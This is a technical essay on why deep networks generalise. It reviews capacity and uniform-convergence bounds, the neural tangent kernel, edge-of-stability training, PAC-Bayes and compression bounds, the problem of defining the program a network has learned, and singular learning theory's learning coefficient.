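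A capacity bound depends on the class of networks and the number of examples, and randomizing the labels changed neither. For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points on random labels, so a valid bound must be at least that large even on true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels, so here it is close to its maximum. Uniform stability measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example is replaced. Zhang and colleagues object that it, too, doesn't depend on whether the labels are true or random.

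Explicit regularisation didn't make the classical account work. Random image cropping and weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so the network achieved most of its accuracy without them. The one exception to the general pattern was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit the random labels when weight decay was on.

This experiment supports only a limited conclusion, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the logic. If the effective class were simple, training and test error would have to stay close together, so random labels would produce a high training error. The training error was nearly zero, so the class is not simple, although the algorithm generalises well. The experiment does not settle whether training tends to select simple members of a complicated class.

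The program synthesis hypothesis includes such a preference, which would explain the table. A fairly short program can capture the regularities behind real labels, whereas 50,000 random labels in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down, so a network can fit them only by storing something like a lookup table. But almost any measure of simplicity would allow the same explanation after the fact, so the experiment is only weak evidence for program length in particular.

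### Why a smaller class may not help

After 2016, many theorists tried to shrink the class of networks that a generalisation bound must cover. One proposal was to cover only networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, since SGD may reach no others. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the number of training examples, $n$. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one example per step. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but two leading bounds rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their starting values with more examples. With ten times the data, the networks made about a third as many mistakes, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger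 batches, but a theory of generalisation should correctly predict whether error rises or falls with more data in an ordinary setting like this one.

Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the problem is uniform convergence itself. In their example, uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound even for the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces, though all of these classifiers generalise well.

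In the example, each input has a short part that carries the label and a long part, with $D$ coordinates, that is noise. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step. Its score for an input is then a signal plus a noise term. The signal is always 4 in the direction of the correct label. On a training example, the noise term adds about 32 in the same direction, because the classifier's weights now include that example's noise. On a new example, the noise term is random, with a typical size of $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D$ is a thousand times $n$, this size is about 1, so the noise rarely outweighs the signal, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one new example in ten thousand.

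If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the signal is still 4 but the noise term becomes about −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The flipped dataset is exactly as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude only a small collection of datasets, the same one for all classifiers, and that collection is too small to contain every classifier's flipped dataset. Some classifier therefore has a test error near 0 and an error of 1 on a dataset that the bound must cover, so the bound can't be much below 1.

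They found the same effect experimentally in a neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The trained network classified new points well. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of them wrong.

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their argument applies only to two-sided bounds, as existing ones effectively are, and doesn't exclude success when training includes weight decay. They conjecture that SGD generally finds a function that is simple on a large scale, with small irregularities around the training examples that almost never affect new examples. If they are right, the exact function that a network computes has a long description even when the useful part is short, so a definition of the effective program must ignore irregularities that have almost no effect on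 the error.

### Very wide networks that hardly change

For a while, the neural tangent kernel looked like the theory that would explain training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018. It describes how a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. For training examples $x_i$ and $x_j$, its value is

$$\Theta_{ij} = \nabla_w f_w(x_i) \cdot \nabla_w f_w(x_j) .$$

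When the steps are very small and the loss is the mean squared error, the list $e$ of errors on the $n$ training examples changes at the rate $-\tfrac{2}{n}\Theta e$. If $\Theta$ stays constant and its smallest eigenvalue $\kappa$ (the least it can stretch any list of errors) is above zero, the errors shrink at least as fast as $\exp(-2\kappa t/n)$, and the training loss goes to zero. The loss then behaves during training like that of a linear model, even though it is still non-convex in the weights.

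In a small network, $\Theta$ changes during training. For the two-weight network $f_w(x) = w_1w_2x$ with the single input $x = 1$, $\Theta$ equals $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so it rose from 10 to 14.4 in the run that started at $(3,1)$ and ended near $(3.35, 1.79)$. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move much less. If $m$ neurons contribute to the output and the network divides their sum by $\sqrt m$, as the theory assumes, each weight only needs to move by about $1/\sqrt m$ to change the output by about 1. With a million neurons, that is a thousandth, so $\Theta$ hardly changes.

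Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) turned this into a proof that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in networks with one hidden layer. The proof needed a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, or around $10^{18}$ neurons for 1,000 examples, before any constants. Later proofs needed much less width. The main objection is that, by the same calculation that proves convergence, each neuron responds to inputs almost exactly as it did before training. The network only learns how to combine a large stock of random features. Theorists call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change. Simon and colleagues list the contrast between lazy and rich training among the simplifying limits they consider most useful.

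Accuracy is a weaker sign of lazy training than it might seem, because a model that learns no features can be more accurate than one able to learn them. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model with fixed, random image filters to CIFAR-10 and got a test error of 17 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the small Inception network without regularisation and 24 per cent for the small AlexNet.

The networks' internal structure is better evidence. The addition network from the first section placed the numbers on circles, with a few frequencies that it came to use during training. Lazy training would have left the random starting features almost unchanged. It might still have fitted the training pairs, but there would have been no circuit to find. A theorem about lazy training therefore can't explain the clearest case of a network that learned an algorithm.

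The broken assumption is easy to miss because it concerns how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width, as well as width itself. If they scale differently, as they do under the μP recipe, features keep changing however wide the network becomes. The convergence proof then no longer applies, because $\Theta$ does not stay fixed.

### Step sizes that the theory rules out

Classical optimisation theory has a guarantee for gradient descent that does not depend on width. It extends the threshold for the simple valley in the previous section to general losses. If the sharpness is at most $S$ in the region where training takes place, each step satisfies

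$$L(w_{\text{new}}) \le L(w) - \eta\Bigl(1 - \frac{\eta S}{2}\Bigr)\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 .$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/S$, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss until the gradient vanishes. The resulting advice is to find out how sharp the loss is and choose a small enough learning rate.

The advice wrongly assumes that sharpness stays fixed when the engineer changes the learning rate. Jeremy Cohen and his collaborators reported in 2021 that sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ during training, so an engineer who halves the learning rate tends to end up with a loss twice as sharp. At that level, which they call the edge of stability, the bracket is zero or slightly negative and the guarantee no longer holds. Yet the loss still falls over longer periods, although it goes up and down from step to step.

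The two-weight network shows how a run can recover from overshooting. With the input $x = 1$, its loss is $(w_1w_2 - 6)^2$, and the sharpness at any solution is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is 74 at $(1,6)$ and 26 at $(2,3)$. At a learning rate of 0.028, the sharpness threshold is about 71, so a run that starts very near $(1,6)$ at first overshoots by more at each step. But each step also multiplies the difference $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ by $1 - 4\eta^2 e^2$, where $e$ is the current error. When the steps are tiny, this factor is almost 1, which is why the difference stayed constant in the earlier example. Here the overshoots make $e$ large enough to shrink the difference, and the sharpness falls with it. Once the sharpness drops below the threshold, the overshoots die away, and the run settles near $(1.04, 5.8)$ with a sharpness of about 69.

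Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) described this mechanism for general losses and called it self-stabilisation. The classical analysis approximates the loss by a parabola, whose sharpness is the same everywhere. They kept the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how sharpness varies with the weights, and found that oscillation pushes the weights towards regions of lower sharpness.

In 2024 Cohen, Damian and colleagues went further and averaged out the oscillation. If the weights swing back and forth in the steepest direction with variance $\sigma^2$, the average gradient is approximately

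$$\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w) .$$

The second term penalizes sharpness. Its strength depends on $\sigma^2$, which must take whatever value keeps the sharpness from rising past $2/\eta$. The resulting equation, called a central flow, closely followed the averaged path of real networks in experiments. The derivation is informal, applies only to training that uses all the data at every step, and assumes that sharpness tends to rise. Even so, it is a good example of what can follow a failed theorem. The old analysis gave an exact threshold, so people could see precisely where it went wrong.

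### Bounds with real numbers in them

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a method called PAC-Bayes to compute the first informative bounds on test error for networks with many more weights than examples. The method requires a prior $P$, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. After training, we choose a second distribution $Q$ around the trained weights, as wide as possible without spoiling the fit. The bound applies to a network that draws fresh weights from $Q$ for every prediction, and it depends on the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which measures how much information it takes to get from $P$ to $Q$. If the weights tolerate a lot of noise, they don't have to be specified precisely, so the divergence is small.

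Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or about 0.094 nats per training image. With a training error of 2.8 per cent, the theorem guarantees a test error of at most 16.1 per cent, and the measured test error was 3.4 per cent. Across six networks, the largest with 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent.

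The divergence is about 7,400 bits, or less than a sixtieth of a bit per weight. Storing the 55,000 labels would take 55,000 bits, so in this sense the network needed much less information than memorising would. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a similar network on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats (about 290,000 bits) and the bound became vacuous. This bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which a capacity bound could not do.

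Later work replaced noise with compression. If a network $h$ can be stored in $C(h)$ bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, then roughly $C(h)\ln 2$ can replace $\ln |H|$ in the uniform bound. Each network then has its own bound, and shorter descriptions give better bounds. This is very close to the hypothesis, since the theorem links a short description to good performance on new data. The theorem holds however the network was produced, so it explains why a compressible network generalises, but it can't explain why training produces compressible networks.

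For language models, bounds that treated whole documents as examples needed so much compression that the models stopped working well. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, counted tokens instead (the words or word fragments that a model predicts). They considered models with $N$ weights, stored at $b$ bits each and trained on $D$ tokens. With $c \approx (N/D)\,b\ln 2$, their bound on the gap between training and expected loss has the form

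$$c\ln V + u\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{2c} + q ,$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens, $u$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $q$ is the loss added by storing the weights coarsely. They give a rough example with 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. The four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which makes 1.8 nats per token. The training loss itself is around 2 nats, so the guarantee is about 3.8, against 10.8 for random guessing. In more familiar terms, the model does as well on its training data as someone choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the theorem guarantees about 45.

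Finzi and colleagues also predict that the bound improves with scale. When developers give larger models proportionally more data, $N/D$ stays the same, while $u$ and $q$ fall. However, the theorem only bounds how well the model would predict the next token if it were drawn again for each context in the training data. It doesn't cover new documents.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity through a dictionary of features instead of the number of weights. Its bound for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, is barely informative, at 14.84 bits per token against 15.62 for random guessing. It guarantees that the model does as well as guessing uniformly among 29,000 of the 50,000 possible tokens, whereas the model's measured loss is equivalent to guessing among about 165. The bound for the larger Gemma-2B is further below random guessing,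 at 13.60 bits against 17.97.

The most useful numbers so far come from a narrower question, which is how well the further training of a finished model generalizes. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) took a language model with 4 billion weights and trained it further on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and database queries. Since the original model stays fixed, the bound only has to count the bits in the update. They first trained a large update on the task, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny update describes weight changes with fixed random matrices and vectors of 16 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above that of the original model and within 6 to 11 per cent of what the tiny update achieved.

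The size of the penalty suggests that an update for mathematics took up about a kilobyte. The original model must be most of the reason that so little information makes such a difference, but the bound does not explain how that model became so easy to adjust. The guarantee also holds only for new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, and nobody has shown that larger models allow as much compression without losing accuracy.

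One weakness of these bounds is that they often apply to a changed version of the trained network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound is for a network with noisy weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that an earlier bound for the language model LLaMA 2 covers a version stored at 2 bits per weight, and may not hold for the original. The change can matter, as the linear example above shows. Deleting the noise part of that classifier produces a new classifier with an excellent bound, but no uniform bound can extend the result to the classifier that training produced.

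Measuring a network's error rate on 10,000 fresh examples usually gives an answer within a percentage point of the true rate, which is far more accurate than any of the bounds above. A bound is still worth having if it connects good performance to a property of the network that people didn't already know was responsible. Compressed size is a promising candidate, but the gap between 3.4 and 16.1 per cent means that other causes could also contribute a lot.

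### A checklist for a formal version of the hypothesis

- The assumptions should hold for networks that people train, or at least someone should be able to measure how far off they are. A proof that works only when features stay fixed can't explain how a network learns an algorithm.
- With real values put in, the result should beat the trivial answer, and it should be about the trained network itself. If it is about a compressed or noisy copy, someone has to show that the copy and the original agree where it matters.
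- The result should depend on the data. It should come out differently for true and random labels, and any error bound should fall as the training set grows, at about the rate that the error does.
- It should predict something that nobody has measured yet. For the program synthesis hypothesis, that could be how the length of the effective program changes when the task gets harder in a known way.
- Its authors should say in advance which measurement would count against it, and how large a discrepancy they would accept before giving it up.

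## Defining which program a network has learned

Predicting how the length of a network's program will change with the task requires a definition of the program. The most obvious candidates, the input-output function and the list of weights, are both precise, but neither distinguishes a network that has found an algorithm from one that has memorised a table.

### Between the weights and the function

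The trigonometric circuit and a complete table of sums modulo 113 compute the same function, but they respond differently to internal changes. Overwriting one entry of the table changes one answer, while moving the number 100 to 101's position on the circuit's circles changes the answers to all 225 pairs that contain 100.

Using the list of weights as the definition has a different fault, since the list's length doesn't depend on what the network learned. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, whether the network memorised its examples or found a rule. The list can also change while the computation stays the same. For example, ten neurons in a hidden layer can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, each with its own list of weights.

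In the discussion under *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a reader named Artemy argued that the hypothesis should therefore refer only to functions. In the mathematical theory of program length, a program is any string that makes a universal computer compute a function. By that standard, a network's weights and a short interpreter together are already a program. All networks of one architecture then have the same program length, but their functions differ in simplicity. How well a network does on new data also depends only on its function, so Artemy suggested replacing "finding short programs" with "finding simple functions".

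Furman replied that there is a third layer, the effective program, between the weights and the function. The weights determine the program, and the program determines the function. His comparison with a programmable chip illustrates this. Every configuration file for a given chip has the same length, but one file may wire up only a few dozen logic blocks while another uses nearly all of them. Two files can also produce different circuits that compute the same function. So neither the length of the file nor the chip's outputs would show how large the circuit is.

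He added that a function counts as simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent works only on the implementation a network currently has, so networks that compute the same function can train differently. Artemy accepted this but pointed out that the claim about good performance on new data is still a claim about functions. That seems right. A description of which functions trained networks compute could leave out the middle layer, but an explanation of how training reaches those functions probably can't.

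### A network with a dead neuron

A network with one input and two neurons shows how the effective program can be smaller than the list of weights:

$$f_w(x) = v_1\max(0,\,u_1x+b_1) + v_2\max(0,\,u_2x+b_2).$$

Suppose all inputs lie between 1 and 2. Let the first neuron have $u_1=2$, $b_1=0$ and $v_1=3$, so that it contributes $6x$. Let the second have $u_2=1$, $b_2=-3$ and $v_2=5$. Its sum, $x-3$, is negative for every input, so it always outputs zero and is called a dead neuron. The network therefore computes $6x$.

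The outgoing weight $v_2$ can now take any value without changing the function. The neuron also stays dead if the incoming weight $u_2$ alone changes to any value below 1.5, or $b_2$ alone to any value below −2. Deleting the neuron would not change the function either, so this network with six weights acts like a network with three.

Furman calls a setting of the weights degenerate, or singular, if some direction of change leaves the function the same to first order. In symbols, there is a direction $d$, not zero, for which

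$$\sum_j d_j\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_j} = 0 \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

Each of the dead neuron's three weights gives such a direction. The live neuron adds one more, because raising $u_1$ and lowering $v_1$ in proportion keeps their product at 6. That leaves two directions that matter, which correspond to the slope and intercept of a straight line.

A degenerate direction leaves the function unchanged only to first order, so moving along it can still change the function. In the earlier toy network, $w_1w_2x$, the point $(0,0)$ is degenerate in both directions, yet raising both weights to 0.1 changes the function slightly, to $0.01x$. Every neuron of this type also allows a trade between its incoming and outgoing weights, so these networks are degenerate everywhere. We therefore learn very little from knowing that a point is degenerate. It is more informative to know how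 many directions are free and how slowly the function changes along them, which the learning coefficient in the next section measures.

The same network also illustrates Furman's reply to Artemy. Change the second neuron to $u_2=1$, $b_2=-1.5$ and $v_2=0$. It now fires whenever $x$ is above 1.5, but its output weight is zero, so the network still computes $6x$. Suppose new data follow the bent line $6x + 2\max(0,\,x-1.5)$. Gradient descent immediately starts raising $v_2$ and can learn the bend. If the second neuron is dead instead, the gradient is exactly zero for all three of its weights, so it stays dead, and the first neuron can't produce this bend alone. The two networks have the same architecture and compute the same function, but only one can learn the new task.

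### No natural border between programs

The next candidate definition assigns each program a region of weight space. Furman objects that the borders between regions would be arbitrary. He imagines a smooth path from a network that runs program A to one that runs program B, where B is A with an extra subroutine. The function changes continuously along the path, and he asks at which point the subroutine appeared.

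In the two-neuron network, let A be the straight line, with $v_2=0$, and let B be the bent one, with $v_2=2$. As $v_2$ rises gradually from 0 to 2, the bend goes from having no effect to changing some outputs by 1. At $v_2=0.001$, it changes outputs by at most 0.0005. If the subroutine counted as existing once $v_2$ passed 0.1, the networks with $v_2=0.0999$ and $v_2=0.1001$ would be running different programs, although their outputs never differ by more than 0.0001.

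The only value of $v_2$ that stands out is zero. A discrete property can jump there while everything else changes smoothly, just as a quadratic becomes a straight line when its leading coefficient reaches zero. Furman's suggestion that a sharp border would require a jump that smoothness seems to forbid is therefore a little too strong. But networks with $v_2$ exactly zero take up no volume in weight space, so training would almost never reach one by chance. Networks with a dead neuron do take up volume, and the border around them is exact. With $u_2=1$, the second neuron becomes active when $b_2$ rises past −2. At $b_2=-1.999$, however, it responds only to inputs above 1.999 and its output never exceeds 0.001, so crossing this border makes almost no difference to what the network does.

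This also happens in real training. For about 8,000 epochs, the addition network used both a memorised solution and a trigonometric one. Any rule that assigned it one program at a time would have to pick an arbitrary epoch for the switch. Furman concludes that the hypothesis needs a geometric notion of a space of programs, which does not exist yet.

### Circuits made of small pieces

Furman describes a program as a composition of pieces that each take only a few inputs, which suggests another definition. The limit on inputs is essential, because a piece that takes every input could be a lookup table of answers. Two numbers from 0 to 112 fit into 14 bits, so a single piece that added them modulo 113 would need a table with $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ rows. About a hundred two-input logic gates can do the same job by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

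Furman claimed that this principle alone yields all of computation, in the form of Boolean circuits. A reader pointed out that a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, whereas a program can accept inputs of any length. An adder for seven-bit numbers, for example, can't add eight-bit ones. A single circuit is therefore not Turing-complete, meaning it can't do everything a general-purpose computer can. Furman agreed that the right notion is a uniform family, with one circuit for each input length and a single program that generates them all. Uniform families can decide exactly the questions that computer programs can. Without the single generating program, a family could solve problems that no program can, because the answers could be wired into its circuits.

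Furman conceded that, with this correction, composition of small pieces is no longer a complete starting point, because the definition of a uniform family already uses a Turing machine. The correction also affects how to measure size. A network with a fixed number of inputs corresponds to one circuit, which is naturally measured by its number of gates. This can be very different from the length of a program, because a short program that runs for a long time turns into a huge circuit. The later theorems about program length are therefore not interchangeable with those about circuit size.

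The definition also doesn't show where the pieces are. Furman's main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a car detector that draws on detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. A neuron usually takes inputs from many neurons in the previous layer, and most of these connections are weak. The car detector is therefore a piece with few inputs only if somebody decides which connections to ignore, and the path from $v_2=0$ to $v_2=2$ showed that such a decision has no natural cutoff.

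### Matching a network to an algorithm

Many researchers now propose an algorithm first and then test whether the network carries it out, using a definition called causal abstraction. An algorithm abstracts a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network's internal activity such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

In one standard test, the network receives four items and must output "same" if the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?", and "different" otherwise. For A, A, B, C the answers are yes and no, so the output should be "different". The test then runs the network on A, D, B, C, copies the part of its activity that supposedly holds the result of the first comparison, and inserts it into the run on A, A, B, C. If the network follows the proposed algorithm, both answers are now no,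 so the output should switch to "same". The share of such swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This kind of test can distinguish a table from a trigonometric circuit even when both give the same answers.

However, the result depends on which matchings one allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a matching may use any invertible function of a layer's activity, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Their theorem rests on mild assumptions: the inputs form a countable set, each layer's activity is different for every input, every output can be produced by some activity in each layer, and the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the theorem holds because a layer that still identifies the input contains enough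 information to work out anything the algorithm would have computed by then. A sufficiently complicated matching can do that computation itself, which makes the result look like something the network had stored.

This would undo the three-layer picture. If every algorithm for the task matches, the shortest match is the shortest algorithm for the function, so the effective program depends only on the function.

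The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied Pythia language models using a task in which the model must work out who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. With a flexible enough matching, a simple algorithm for this task reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the accuracy must have come from the matching.

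Sutter and colleagues found that, for a model with 410 million weights, a matching function with eight layers worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before it began. By the end, functions with one or two layers worked perfectly and linear ones came close. Training had therefore made the algorithm easier to find, and the complexity of the simplest matching that works might measure this. A definition could choose the algorithm and matching with the smallest combined length. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a matching's complexity against its accuracy. They report that the same question came up in an earlier debate about probes, small models that read information out of a network, and was never resolved.

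Most researchers require the matching to be linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists commonly do the same when they compare brains with computational models. It also reports that nobody knows of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This gives the restriction some support, though people who search with linear tools will mostly find linear variables. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences clearly store the symbols non-linearly, so linearity can't be part of what "program" means for networks in general, though it may be a good working assumption about language models.

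### Many readings of one small network

Simple matchings do not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every part of it, and they found 85 sub-networks that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed.

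They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, by splitting its activity into a range that means true and a range that means false. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The sub-networks had about 536 consistent readings each on average, and 45,543 in total. Starting from the algorithms gave a similar result. With only two candidates, they found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted perfectly under every swap.

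As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. XOR is an extreme case, because a function with only four possible inputs constrains very little. The number of readings fell when a network had to compute up to four different gates at once. But even in a larger network trained on a harder task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that performed the task.

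Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since it seems odd to reject a completely different one because it uses one more node. They also suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Many of the 85 sub-networks might fail it, because each was judged as if the rest of the network did not exist.

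This ambiguity is less serious for the program synthesis hypothesis than for people who want to know how a particular network works. Several programs can tie for the shortest way to print a string, but their length, which is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, is still well defined. Similarly, a formal version of the hypothesis could work even if the same network had thousands of readings, as long as it fixed in advance which readings are allowed and used the length of the shortest.

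### Comparing programs without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to use the ambiguity. Since many networks can implement one algorithm, they define two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They turn this into a distance by measuring how far an implementation of one algorithm can be from the nearest implementation of the other. This distance can grow gradually, so the definition doesn't need a border between programs.

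A definition of which program a network has learned needs a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that without one, any two networks that compute the same function count as equivalent. This is obvious at the coarsest level, where both networks consist of a single step from input to output. Sun and Toneva also construct a third network that runs the two side by side and averages their outputs, so that each of the two is a valid description of the third.

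Their last argument applies when each network has a component that does nothing, such as a dead neuron. There is a one-to-one correspondence between single numbers and lists of numbers. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324. The idle component in each network can therefore encode all the internal activity of the other, which makes each network a relabelling of the other. Such a relabelling is unreasonable, but ruling it out means restricting the allowed matchings beforehand, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem also requires.

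Given those choices, Sun and Toneva can compare two networks without knowing what algorithm either runs. They make a variant of the first network that should run the same algorithm, and check whether the first network's internal activity is closer to the variant's or to the second network's. If all three share an algorithm, each outcome should happen about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

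They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and produced 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that shared an algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting algorithm and one duplicate-finding algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected partial similarity as well as identity. The test was favourable, though, because the training procedure had forced every network to follow its assigned algorithm.

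Sun and Toneva also tried pretrained language models on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models solve it with different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, they made the variants by altering only components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had identified, so the method still depended on already knowing the circuit.

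The score also does not measure the length of the shared algorithm. A theorem that compares a network's program with the shortest one that fits the data would need that length as well.

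## Singularities: why ordinary statistics fails and what replaces it

Singular learning theory assigns a size to each setting of a network's weights, and two settings that compute the same function can have different sizes. This makes it the leading candidate for the missing measure of the effective program's length. The theory was developed because the usual statistical measure of a model's size, its number of parameters, depends on a condition that networks violate.

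### Why the Fisher matrix has to be invertible

Suppose the data come from $f_{w_0}(x)$ plus random noise of variance 1, for some weights $w_0$. From here on, the loss $L$ is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. Write $K(w)$ for the amount by which the expected loss at $w$ exceeds the expected loss at $w_0$. With this kind of noise it is half the average squared difference between $f_w$ and $f_{w_0}$. Close to $w_0$,

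$$K(w) \approx \tfrac12 (w-w_0)^\top I\,(w-w_0), \qquad I_{jk} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_j}\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_k}\right],$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information matrix at $w_0$. If $I$ is invertible, $K$ rises in every direction, like a bowl.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the weights and, after $n$ examples, has a posterior distribution that favours weights that fit them well. Weights stay plausible roughly while $nK(w)$ is below 1, so the plausible part of the bowl is about $1/\sqrt n$ wide in each direction. The posterior is then close to a normal distribution with covariance $I^{-1}/n$. With $d$ weights, the plausible volume shrinks as $n^{-d/2}$, so minus its logarithm grows as $\tfrac d2\log n$. Classical statisticians add this penalty to the total loss $nL$ and choose the model with the lowest sum.

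The two-weight network $w_1w_2x$ with target $6x$ already breaks this argument. If $x^2$ averages 1, then at $(2,3)$

$$I = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6\\ 6 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det I = 9\cdot4-6\cdot6 = 0 .$$

The matrix $I$ has no inverse, so the normal approximation has no covariance. The posterior remains a ridge along the curve $w_1w_2=6$, however much data arrives. $I$ also has no inverse at any other degenerate point, because a direction that leaves the function unchanged to first order contributes nothing to $I$.

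Counting parameters also gives absurd results for real networks. Zhang and his co-authors trained a small image classifier with 1.65 million weights on 50,000 examples, so its classical penalty is about 8.9 million nats. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes uses no weights and gives a total loss of only 115,000 nats on those examples. The classical rule would rank this random guessing above a network that labels most new images correctly.

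### Watanabe's volume law

Watanabe's replacement starts from the volume directly and doesn't assume a bowl. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the weights with $K(w)<\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity $m$ is a positive whole number. After $n$ examples the plausible weights are those with $K$ below about $1/n$, and setting $\varepsilon=1/n$ gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

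$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a term that stays bounded}.$$

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, assigns to the data. $L_n$ is the loss on the $n$ examples. If the Fisher matrix is invertible, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m=1$, which recovers the classical penalty. In general $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$ and can be far smaller. For the image classifier to beat random guessing, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 10,600, rather than the classical 825,000.

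Four small examples show where the exponents come from. Each weight is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The third column gives the length or area at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

| $K(w)$ | Length or area where $K<\varepsilon$ | At $\varepsilon=0.0001$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1 |
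| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$ | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |

The first valley is an ordinary parabola. The second has a flatter bottom, so ten times as much of the line lies within the same tolerance. The third is the valley of the two-weight network when the target is zero, up to a factor of two. Its good weights form a cross along both axes, unlike a normal distribution. The logarithm comes from the arms, which narrow slowly away from the centre. The last row is a regular model with two parameters, and its good region is about 700 times smaller than the cross.

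The general proof relies on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities. Hironaka showed, roughly, that new coordinates can turn the zero set of any analytic function (one given locally by a power series) into pieces on which the function is a product of powers, as in the third row. The volume of each piece then follows from an integral like the ones above.

The free energy formula needs more assumptions, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists them in full. The examples must be independent draws from one source, the log-probabilities must vary analytically with the weights, and all the best-fitting weights must make the same predictions. Many networks use the function $\max(0,z)$, which is not analytic at $z=0$, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

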